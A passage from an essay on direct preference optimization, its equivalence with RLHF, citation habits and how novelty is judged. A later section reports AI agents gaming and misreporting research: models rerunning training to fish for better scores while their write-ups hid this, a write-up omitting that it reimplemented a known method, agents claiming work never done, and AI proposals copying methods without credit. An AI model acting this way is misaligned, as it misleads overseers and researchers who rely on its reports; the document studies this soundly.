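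Some of the confirmed problems would matter for preference learning, including a flawed theorem, padding that distorted an evaluation, and a loss function in the code that did not match the theory. Readers would miss that mismatch if they checked only the derivation of a new loss. If they only reran the code, they would credit the theory with the results of a different loss.

One attempt concerned a paper on training models to reason. *Reproduction logbook* lists five of the paper's claims as verified and one as false. The false claim was that rewarding good intermediate steps both discourages shortcuts and improves reasoning. In the paper's own released results on its hardest problems, two versions of this reward cut the rate of shortcuts from 46% to 38% and 25%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 42.8% to 3.1% and 0.7%. The claim could be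 checked against a table of these results without any new training.

Outside the challenge, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether online DPO on recent models benefits from selecting the most informative comparisons. This selection had little advantage over choosing comparisons at random. The experiments cover several models, datasets, judges and seeds, so they address transfer directly.

### Why reproduction cannot detect redundancy

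The challenge also included Yang and colleagues' theorem about when DPO and RLHF agree. *Conditional DPO / RLHF Reproduction Poster* describes an audit of its mathematical claims for prompts with a finite number of answers. The audit did not involve training language models or reproducing the benchmark results.

Numerical checks can easily miss the error in this theorem. A program could test the stated condition on thousands of random rewards and reference policies, and the condition would always correctly predict which answer RLHF's optimal policy favours. This would seem to confirm the theorem unless the program also computed DPO's optimum.

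A correct proof is easier to reproduce than an experimental result. Anyone can repeat the argument that linear SPIN has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning, and it holds for every model that meets its assumptions. That reliability doesn't show that the result is new, since the formula for RLHF's optimal policy was equally reliable when physicists used it earlier. A useful empirical finding may not hold for other models. Training on a single example greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math, which is valuable to people who use that model, but the method usually failed on other model families.

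Reproduction can remove false results from the literature but not redundant ones, because a redundant method can pass empirical tests as easily as a new one. Suppose someone published DPO under a new name, with $\beta$ written as $1/\tau$. The code would run, outsiders could rebuild the method from the paper, and it would work on every model where DPO works. It would probably have a better record than a new loss, because thousands of developers have already tested it under its old name.

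## Citations and how equivalence results spread

Readers usually trace a result to its source by following citations. A paper that presented DPO under a new name might well cite the original, and a careful reader could then compare the two. But many people learn of a result through citations without ever reading its proof, and the citing papers tend to omit the conditions under which it holds. No bibliometric study seems to have followed the equivalence between DPO and RLHF through the literature, so the evidence has to come from individual papers and from studies of citation in science generally.

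### How the conditions disappear

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues state the most important condition for their derivation of the optimum. They assume a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning the policy can be any distribution over answers. Gopalan and colleagues' example of DPO making a policy worse than its reference depends on breaking this assumption. The abstract of the DPO paper omits the assumption and describes DPO as a way to solve the standard RLHF problem with a simple classification loss. It also doesn't mention the four earlier works that Rafailov and colleagues credit for the formula for the optimum in the body of the paper.

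The same thing happens in Fan's paper on the Bayesian reading of RLHF. In the abstract, Fan promises "a single chain of equivalences" that covers fine-tuning on reward-weighted samples. In the body, Fan explains that the equivalence with RLHF applies only to the target distribution, which practical RLHF algorithms may not reach. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that PPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning produce the same model.

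Later papers can shorten a claim further. Yang and colleagues attribute the quotation "DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF" to the DPO paper. In that paper's introduction, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". Without the word "implicitly", the claim seems to be that the two formulas are the same, which is easy to refute. Yang and colleagues do so in part of their theorem, where they compare RLHF's objective with DPO's loss and call them fundamentally different, but Rafailov and colleagues never denied that the formulas differ.

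Steven Greenberg documented a more serious case in medicine in 2009. He examined 242 papers that discussed whether a particular protein contributes to a muscle disease, and the 675 citations among them on that question. Most of the citations went to papers that supported the idea, and few to papers with contrary data. Some authors also cited hypotheses as if they were facts. Shortening DPO's equivalence result is a milder problem, because the theorem is true wherever its conditions hold.

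### Seven papers from 2025 and 2026

Seven recent papers give an idea of how authors now introduce the mathematics behind DPO. They came from a search for papers that restate it, not from a random draw, so they illustrate the range of practice but not how common each practice is. Three of them, by Fan, by Yang and colleagues and by Zhang and Zhang, have already come up. The other four are:

- Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, adapt DPO to data in which some recorded choices are the reverse of what the annotator meant.
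- Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, try to stop DPO from making preferred answers less likely.
- *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the outputs of small models to train larger ones.
- Kuwata (2026), in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, applies DPO outside language models.

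The table gives the source each paper credits for the optimum or the rewritten reward, and the conditions the paper mentions in the same passage.

| Paper | Source credited | Conditions mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Peng and colleagues (2019) | Bradley-Terry model |
| Yang and colleagues | the DPO paper | Bradley-Terry model; their own condition on the reference policy |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | the DPO paper | Bradley-Terry model |
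| Luo and colleagues | the DPO paper | Bradley-Terry model |
| Kuwata | the DPO paper, for a "mathematical reformulation" | none |
| Fan | relative entropy policy search and related work | bounded rewards; reference policy covers every answer considered |
| Zhang and Zhang | a Gibbs identity, from a 2017 paper | finite set of answers, all possible under the reference policy |

The seven papers credit four different sources for the formula, which is much older than any of them. The paper by Peng and colleagues is one of four works that the DPO paper credits, so Xu and colleagues may have found it there. Three papers credit the formula to the DPO paper, which attributes it to others. Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, called this the palimpsestic syndrome, in which readers credit an idea to whoever passed it on to them. The name comes from manuscripts in which newer writing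 covers the old.

Where they introduce DPO or the optimum, none of the seven papers mentions that DPO and RLHF agree only if the policy class contains the optimal policy. For some papers this does no harm. Luo and colleagues work out how the gradient of DPO's loss changes the model's probabilities, and their analysis would be just as valid if the loss had no connection with RLHF. Xu and colleagues head their derivation "DPO as efficient RLHF", but their new loss only corrects the estimated choice probabilities for labels that may be reversed.

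The omission matters more when a paper draws a new conclusion from the shortened claim. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* credits the DPO paper with showing that the implicit reward is an "unbiased approximation of explicit reward". But even an exact optimal policy recovers only differences between rewards, so its implicit rewards are not unbiased estimates of the true ones. Trained policies add further errors.

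The method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* does not need an unbiased estimate. It favours words that the small model's preference training made more likely, and so tends to select answers with a high implicit reward. This works as long as better answers to a prompt have higher implicit rewards. The paper tests this directly and finds a strong linear correlation between implicit rewards and those of a separate reward model. The citation was therefore unnecessary, but another author could now cite this paper as further support for the claim about bias.

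People seem to copy citations from one another. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury studied about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper and found misprints in 196 of them. Only 45 of these misprints were distinct, which suggests that many authors had copied the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. That estimate is rough, since a person can read a paper and still copy the reference to save typing.

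Citation databases can't detect a wrong description either. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues appear to confuse two papers about DPO's limits, but each paper still gains one citation. They credit Im and Li (2024) with studying reward models and policies of different capacity, which is the subject of Shi and colleagues' paper. They credit Shi and colleagues with showing that DPO prioritises behaviours that are easy to tell apart, which is a result from Im and Li.

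Yang and colleagues do state the usual conditions elsewhere in their paper, for a version of their method that has no reward model. To prove that this version matches a constrained form of RLHF, they assume Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy class that approximately contains the target, a finite random sample, and training that ends close to the best available policy. If the approximation, sampling and training errors all shrank to zero, the same assumptions would also make DPO and RLHF agree, whatever the reference policy.

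### Why old sources go uncited

Natural language processing papers mostly cite recent work. In 2023, Janvijay Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers in the field. About 62% of the works cited in those papers had been published within the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of cited papers rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall. In 2024, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues compared the field with 20 others, using about 240 million papers. In natural language processing, the average age of citations had fallen by 12.8% from its peak, compared with 5.5% in machine learning. Growth in the number of publications did not fully explain the decline.

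In 2026, an author with these habits would cite the DPO paper for the optimum rather than the 2010 work on relative entropy policy search. Besides age, a result's name may affect whether its source gets cited. Four of the seven papers cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, perhaps because the model is named after them. The formula for the optimum has no single name in this literature, so an author who wants to credit it has to know which field to search.

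Authors also fail to cite recent work that resembles their own. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) used software to find passages with closely similar content in more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, including machine learning. They compared each paper with a fixed-size sample of work from the five years before it and excluded pairs that shared an author. Citations linked only 5.3% of the matched pairs. A manual check of 176 pairs gave an estimate of 6.7%. The number of matched pairs rose from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but the number linked by a citation rose only from 27 to 36, so the linked share fell from about 9% to under 3%.

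These figures don't show that 95% of the authors overlooked a predecessor. Two papers can describe the same idea because both learned it from a third, which they may both cite. Most of the matches also concern a passage rather than a paper's main contribution. Since the comparison goes back only five years, it would miss a formula that someone took from physics or economics decades ago.

### Counts for the DPO paper

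The DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, collected citations quickly. Slides on the paper, apparently from July 2024, list 964 citations without naming the citation index. That is roughly 69 a month over the paper's first fourteen months or so. In March 2026, Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranked it second among NeurIPS 2023 papers, based on citations in research papers and granted patents. The ranking accounts for age because all the papers in it appeared at the same conference.

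A fair comparison between the DPO paper and the papers that limit the equivalence would require citation counts from one index, taken when each paper was the same age. Swamy and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2025 and reached fourteen months in May 2026. Gopalan and colleagues' paper appeared in October 2025 and won't reach that age until the end of 2026. Both would be far behind the DPO paper in today's totals even if they were gaining citations just as fast.

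Even papers of the same age can be cited for different reasons. Anyone who trains a model with DPO has a reason to cite the paper that introduced it, whether or not they care about its relation to RLHF. Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open tools. Fewer people have a reason to cite a theorem about the limits of DPO. A developer could use the theorem to collect better comparisons without publishing anything that cites it.

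### Citations, replication and novelty

Larger studies of other fields suggest that corrections have little effect on citations. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of papers whose findings had been tested by three replication projects. The papers came from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap did not change after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

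Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results, which would explain why the weaker findings attract more attention. The figure of 153 is uncertain because the averages come from a small number of papers with very uneven citation counts. A 2022 study by Paul von Hippel supports the finding about corrections. He followed 98 psychology articles before and after other researchers tried to replicate them. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced citations by 5% to 9%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original also cited the replication.

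An equivalence theorem with a missing condition differs from an experiment that fails to replicate, because restoring the condition repairs the theorem, and most papers that cite DPO do not depend on the theorem. The studies of how failed replications are cited are still relevant to how people learn of such a repair. If psychology papers rarely mention a failed replication of the study they cite, we shouldn't expect researchers writing about DPO to track down every result about realizability.

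Early citation counts can also underrate unusual work. In a 2017 paper, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research articles from 2001 in all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations across distant areas. About 11% of papers made at least one new combination. The most novel papers were less likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations in the first few years, but almost 60% more likely after fifteen years. Their citation counts also varied more, so many never attracted much attention.

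By this evidence, the low citation count of a recent paper that connects DPO to economics is a poor predictor of its eventual importance, although DPO itself was recognized almost immediately. A novelty measure based on reference lists would probably also miss much of what is new in preference learning, because many of these papers cite work from the same few conferences. A paper can combine two well-known formulas in a new way and still have an ordinary reference list.

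In a 2021 study of 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, Johan Chu and James Evans also found that citations concentrate more on already famous papers in larger fields. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. Chu and Evans think that researchers faced with too many new papers fall back on well-known papers. Their data are observational, and fields change in other ways as they grow. But the explanation fits a literature with dozens of DPO variants, where citing the original is the safe choice and readers can easily miss a late correction among the month's other papers.

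### The disruption index

A raw count treats a paper that replaced its predecessors like one that sent readers back to them. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed an index in 2017 to separate the two. It sorts later papers into three groups. Let $n_i$ be the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references, $n_j$ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $n_k$ the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The disruption index is

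$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}.$$

The disruption index ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that people who cite a paper no longer cite the earlier work it cites, and a negative value means that they usually cite both.

A hypothetical paper P rewrites a known result and cites two older sources. Of the ten later papers that cite P or its sources, five cite only P, two cite P and one of the sources, and three cite only the sources. The index is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. In the other rows of the table, the citations around P change but its content does not.

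| Change | $n_i$ | $n_j$ | $n_k$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| P has no recorded references | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three papers that cited P alone add one of its sources | 2 | 5 | 3 | −0.30 |
| Ten more papers cite only the sources | 5 | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |

The second row is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect re-derivations. If P cited nothing because it was written without knowledge of the older sources, it would get the highest possible score. The index would rate an unknowing rediscovery as more disruptive than a reformulation with the same content that cites its sources.

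The DPO paper has the opposite problem. At least six of the seven papers in the sample cite both the DPO paper and something from its reference list, such as Bradley and Terry's article or the paper that introduced PPO. These papers count toward $n_j$ and lower DPO's score, although most cite the older works only as background. Thousands of other papers cite PPO without citing DPO and add to $n_k$, so DPO's index is probably close to zero regardless of what the paper contributed.

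In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations from the first five years after publication. The average score for papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by 100% in the physical sciences between 1945 and 2010. The average for patents fell by between 79% and 92% from 1980 to 2010, depending on the technology. They concluded that science and technology were becoming less disruptive.

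Vincent Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that missing references had produced the reported decline, a conclusion they drew after removing the affected records. Papers and patents with no recorded references score 1, as in the second row of the table, and make up a larger share of the older data. Most of these documents did contain references, but the database had failed to capture them. Holst and colleagues also found that a plotting mistake had hidden these records in the published charts.

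Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant without these records, even in Holst and colleagues' own regression. They also argued that their critics had used a database with nearly three times as many papers that lack references. The reply makes it less likely that the whole decline is an artefact. The size of the decline is still uncertain, because with millions of papers a trend can be statistically significant but much smaller than the original charts suggested.

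Alexander Petersen and colleagues separately objected in 2024 that reference lists have grown longer over the decades, a trend known as citation inflation. Doron-Arad and Mossel also mention this objection. Longer lists make a paper that cites P more likely to also cite one of P's sources, as in the third row. They also mean that P has more sources, which later papers can cite without citing P. Both effects can lower the index even if new work is as original as before. Park and colleagues had tried to allow for this in their study by adjusting the index for the number of references and by comparing the network with randomly reshuffled versions. Holst and colleagues answered that the reshuffled networks kept the records with no references, and that in a proper comparison, random citation produces a similar decline.

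The dispute is about averages over decades, and better data may resolve it. Applying the index to a single paper has a more basic problem, because the result depends on what the paper's authors chose to cite and on what later authors cite out of habit.

### What a count can say about an equivalence

Of the six papers that clearly cite the DPO paper, only the one by Yang and colleagues makes a claim that depends on the equivalence of DPO and RLHF, and that paper disputes the equivalence. The other five would need little or no change if DPO and RLHF turned out never to have the same optimum, even under ideal conditions. Luo and colleagues could keep their analysis of DPO's gradient, and Xu and colleagues could keep their loss, though they would need to change a heading. Kuwata's handwriting model would work as well as before, and so would the selection of answers in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong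 Generalization*. Zhang and Zhang use the formula for RLHF's optimum, which doesn't involve DPO.

The DPO paper's large citation count is good evidence that many researchers found the method worth using, extending or criticizing. It is very weak evidence that the equivalence is correct, and it can't show that the underlying mathematics was new, since authors readily credit the DPO paper with a formula from earlier work. A low count for a paper that corrects the equivalence is just as hard to interpret, because the paper may be recent, hard to find or useful mainly to people who don't publish.

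Citations would be more informative about an equivalence if someone read the citing papers and counted those that derive or predict something from it. Swamy and colleagues' experiment would qualify because it tested a prediction they had drawn from the equivalence, but a paper that only repeats the derivation in its preliminaries would not.

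## Novelty claims and how reviewers and software judge them

A paper has no citations on the day it appears, so a reader judging its novelty has to rely on the paper's own claims and, some months later, on its reviewers' opinion of them. These claims would become less reliable if claims of novelty grew faster than actual novelty, a trend called novelty inflation.

Detecting inflation in novelty claims requires measuring both how often abstracts make them and how often they are true. Suppose 20 of every 100 abstracts claim a new result, and half of those claims are true. If ten years later 40 of every 100 make the claim and 20 are right, the claims are as reliable as before. If only 10 are right, the claims have inflated. A program that counts the word "novel" would show the same doubling in both cases.

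### Counting claims

In 2015 Christiaan Vinkers, Joeri Tijdink and Willem Otte searched four decades of abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for 25 positive words such as "novel", "innovative" and "unprecedented". The share of abstracts with at least one of these words rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. The share with negative words rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%. In 2022 Neil Millar, Bojan Batalo and Brian Budgell reported a similar trend in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Of the 139 promotional adjectives they tracked from 1985 to 2020, 130 became more common.

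Some promotional language is informative. In 2024 Hao Peng and colleagues analysed tens of thousands of funded and unfunded applications to three large funders. Applications with a higher share of promotional words were more likely to win funding, in some cases twice as likely. They also contained more innovative ideas by a separate measure, and the papers that came out of them tended to have more impact. The study can't show that the wording caused the success, because people with strong ideas may describe them with more confidence. It also doesn't rule out that all proposals are becoming bolder, since the boldest wording could still mark the best ones.

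In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) reports that she and several colleagues read 100 highly cited machine learning papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences and recorded the values each paper appealed to. Of the 67 values they found, performance was the most common, building on past work came second and novelty sixth. Authors often called a method new outright, but sometimes only implied it with phrases such as "we propose". Counting words such as "novel" would miss these implied claims, and would also miss the word "secretly" in the DPO paper's subtitle, which presents the result as a discovery without any of the usual adjectives. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) classifies whole sentences and includes novelty among its ten values. That should give a better count of novelty claims, but it doesn't measure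 how many are true.

### Measuring newness

Doron-Arad and Mossel measured how much papers overlap with recent work. From 2015 to 2020, about 0.43% of the text in an average paper closely resembled a passage in their sample of that work. By 2025 the figure was 1.34%, and a quarter of papers had at least one such passage. They then used a language model to summarize the main idea of each matched passage and compare the summaries. The model classified 139 pairs from 2025 as expressing the same idea, more than five times the yearly average for 2015–2020.

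The increase in shared ideas is hard to interpret because the software looked for them only among passages that already had similar wording. If researchers now phrase things more alike, the software will find more shared ideas even if ideas are repeated no more often than before. Language models probably encourage similar phrasing, although the increase seems to have begun in 2021, before ChatGPT. Doron-Arad and Mossel caution that similarity in text is not the same as a lack of new ideas, since a new finding can be described in familiar sentences.

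Another approach is to count discoveries directly. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts discoveries, such as inventions or more efficient algorithms, across many problems and looks for a change of pace around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and mistakes probably remain, according to the page. Such counts suit problems with a record to beat, which leaves out results like a proof that two losses share an optimum. Nobody seems to have compiled a similar series for preference learning, so it is unknown whether claims in that field have inflated.

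### What reviewers can judge

In 2025 NeurIPS told its reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that new insight from evaluating existing methods was equally valuable. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main language-processing conferences, counts "the results are not novel" as a lazy criticism unless the reviewer supports it with references. Under these rules, authors could openly present an equivalence between two known losses and ask reviewers to judge what it explains, but authors who expect reviewers to ignore the rules still have a reason to call the result a new method.

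Most evidence on reviewer agreement concerns overall verdicts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% and rejected three quarters of each other's choices. The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but a single decision is still weak evidence about a paper.

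Reviewers can disagree on novelty because they know different literatures. In *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) point out that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier knowledge, and that no collection covers every discipline and period. A reviewer who knows the literature on language models could reasonably call DPO's formula for recovering rewards new, while an economist would recognize Hotz and Miller's relation in it. Their scores shouldn't be averaged, because one reviewer who can name an earlier paper with the same result outweighs any number who have never seen it.

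Zhao and Zhang also describe reviewers as conservative towards very novel work, but the evidence is mixed. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers score 15 medical proposals, and the more novel ones received lower scores. But in 2022 Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that editors at 49 journals were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts. Boudreau's team measured novelty by unusual combinations of subject terms, and Teplitskiy's by unusual combinations of cited journals, so neither measure would detect an old formula rewritten in new symbols.

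Even when reviewers score novelty separately, other qualities affect the score. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) studied ICLR, a machine learning conference that asked reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to rate "technical novelty and significance". From the papers on which reviewers agreed, they took the 100 rated highest and the 100 rated lowest. In 93.5% of cases, a high rating went with acceptance or a low rating with rejection. Part of this overlap arises because the question also asks about significance. The overlap is probably smaller for ordinary papers, since the sample contains only extreme cases.

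These scores are a poor standard for testing software. RAG-Novelty, a program that has a language model rate a paper alongside related work, had a correlation of 0.69 with them. When Liu and Zhai swapped in the related work of a randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The program's ratings evidently depended on the title and abstract, not on earlier work. Liu and Zhai also report that the correlation disappears among accepted papers, but this is weaker evidence because their figures imply that only one of the 89 accepted papers came from the low-rated group, which leaves little difference in novelty to detect.

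### Three axioms and ten systems

Liu and Zhai's benchmark does without novelty labels. They keep a paper $P$ fixed, change the pool $C$ of other papers it is compared with, and check whether the novelty score $s(P, C)$ moves in the right direction. They propose three axioms:

- Redundancy: the score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content. Adding an exact copy, for example, should give $s(P, C \cup \{P\}) < s(P, C)$.
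- Relevance: the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- Temporality: the score should fall as the pool moves later in time, because later work has had more opportunity to absorb the paper's ideas.

The evaluation tested ten systems on 100 papers sampled from each of ten AI research topics. Four of the systems convert texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, and base their scores on the distances between them. One, ARC, compares words, and the other five use language models. The table shows how often the scores from eight of the systems moved in the right direction. Ties count as failures, so a score that never moves gets 0% and one that moves at random gets about 50%.

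| System | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of its claims added | Pool from a distant field | Pool of later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 100 | 99 | 66 | 100 | 42 |
| Neighbourhood density | 99 | 97 | 53 | 99 | 36 |
| SemNovel | 43 | 40 | 51 | 5 | 54 |
| FastText outlier factor | 52 | 50 | | 65 | 50 |
| NovaScore | 73 | 49 | 43 | 46 | 31 |
| AI Scientist judge | 70 | 73 | 50 | 89 | 40 |
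| RAG-Novelty | 28 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 17 |
| ARC | 100 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first four systems use embeddings. The best of them catches nearly every copy or paraphrase, but its success rate falls to 66% when Liu and Zhai reword a quarter of the paper's claims and spread them across other papers. Most of the tested systems therefore catch repeated wording far better than repeated ideas. No system reliably lowers a paper's score when the pool contains later work instead of the newest earlier work.

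The two systems missing from the table don't produce scores. One ranks papers in a tournament, and a paper's rank dropped about equally whether Liu and Zhai added a copy, a paraphrase or an unrelated paper. The other, OpenNovelty, writes an assessment with cited evidence and did much better. In tests on 100 papers, it identified every exact copy, nearly every paraphrase and 76–78% of the cases with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 papers whose pools Liu and Zhai had not changed. Language models can therefore recognize repeated content when a system makes them check it claim by claim.

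Planted claims are artificial, so Liu and Zhai also collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. They tried three of the systems on these cases. Adding the named work to the pool lowered the minimum-distance score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was already closer, so the score did not change. Yet the named work had a median rank of eight among the disputed paper's neighbours, so a list of the ten closest papers would have shown it to a reviewer at least half the time. This makes the software more useful for search than for scoring.

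### Why a change of variables is hard to catch

A paraphrase of a paper about reward models is still about reward models. A reparameterization can change the symbols, the motivation and the vocabulary all at once. Let $a$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the preferred answer's probability, $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$, and let $b$ be the same factor for the rejected answer. DPO's loss on the pair is

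$$-\log\sigma(\beta\log a - \beta\log b) = -\log\frac{a^\beta}{a^\beta + b^\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, both sides equal $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.288. An author who began with the right-hand side could describe the answers as species competing for a share of total growth, without mentioning rewards, logistic functions or the Bradley-Terry model. Readers of the abstract would have little reason to think of DPO, and software that compares wording would probably miss the connection too. Doron-Arad and Mossel's program, for example, accepts a match only if two passages share at least six distinctive words.

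It is just as easy to make the opposite error and overlook a new method because its wording is familiar. Papers on DPO and IPO share most of their vocabulary, yet the two methods can favour different answers. A program that relied on wording would rate the species paper as more novel than IPO, although only IPO has a new loss.

Comparing the formulas, as Opal is meant to do for preference losses, is more reliable. Anyone can also evaluate two losses on a few random inputs and check whether the numbers agree. But this only works once someone has thought of the right formula to compare with. Even a program that recognized every known formula could not determine whether a paper had found a valuable new use for one.

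### Reuse in AI-generated research

AI-written research can appear novel while reusing existing methods without credit. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated a language model's research proposals as more novel than people's. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to presume copying and look for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-written proposals and papers and reported that 18 had copied or substantially borrowed their methods without credit. Researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of the documents.

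One confirmed case came from the examples that Si and colleagues published. The proposal measured a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was an existing paper's weighted adjacency matrix under a new name. The other steps of the method also matched that paper one by one. The reviewers in the original study had not noticed the overlap.

The 24% figure has no human baseline, because Gupta and Pruthi did not ask the experts to search equally hard for the sources of human proposals. People who expect copying may also find it too readily, although confirmation by the source authors reduces this risk. Five of the 12 cases came from 14 examples that earlier studies had showcased. The confirmed rate was 19% among the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated themselves with a model from 2024.

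Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Language models recognized about 89% of the copies when shown each one with its source. When they had to find the source with a search engine for papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it received. Finding the source was therefore harder than recognizing it, and the same is probably true for a reparameterized loss. The test contained only copies, so it doesn't show how often the software would wrongly flag an original proposal. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) cites a separate report, by the journalist Ananya, of AI-generated papers that recycle ideas without attribution.

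AI agents can also exaggerate the results of their own experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. SDPO trains a model on its own earlier mistakes and, despite its name, is not a variant of DPO. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous count, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for slower training and removed gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

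Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups explained the new mechanisms at length, even though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods behind them. Epoch AI could see the discrepancy because it had the models' reasoning, which reviewers of human papers don't have.

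The problem extends beyond machine learning. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and the conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

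Benchmarks that score only performance would miss much of the distinction between new and known methods. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2026) reports results for 13 models on 45 AI development tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score. An agent earns the same credit on these tasks for applying a known method as for inventing one.

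### When the model may already know the answer

Prior exposure to a result makes it hard to tell discovery from recall. While Epoch AI was finishing its study, newer models appeared that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but its write-up did not mention this. Someone who read only the write-up might have credited Astra with an independent discovery. Failure is still informative when models seem to have had prior exposure to the result. The newer models did not fully match SDPO, so they must also have had trouble implementing the idea.

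Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers, to avoid direct exposure to the papers themselves. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, and the original papers' authors graded what it wrote. They rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall but 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality. Originality was the first paper's highest mark, so these reviewers did not simply mark novelty down because the work was poor. However, they knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are too few for a general conclusion.

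Outside such experiments, the training data are usually secret. Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that outsiders therefore cannot establish whether a model derived a result or restated one from its training data. A user may declare a result new because the model reported finding no earlier version, even though the training data could contain one in another language or notation. The argument is stronger for equivalence results in preference learning, where the earlier version may be a single step in an economics paper, than for famous open problems, where specialists would normally know of an earlier solution.

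A current model can derive the DPO loss on request, but this is weak evidence that it could have invented DPO, because the derivation probably appeared many times in its training data. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before May 2023, give it the RLHF objective and the Bradley-Terry model, and ask for a way to train without a separate reward model.

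## What developers adopted

Developers have little reason to care whether a method is new, provided it helps them train a good model. Unlike reviews and novelty scores, their technical reports show which results changed practice, and in some, the team explains why it chose a method.

### Methods in released models

Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta also added a supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3. Ai2 found that DPO and PPO gave similar results in a limited comparison and chose DPO because it needed less compute. It followed DPO with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct.

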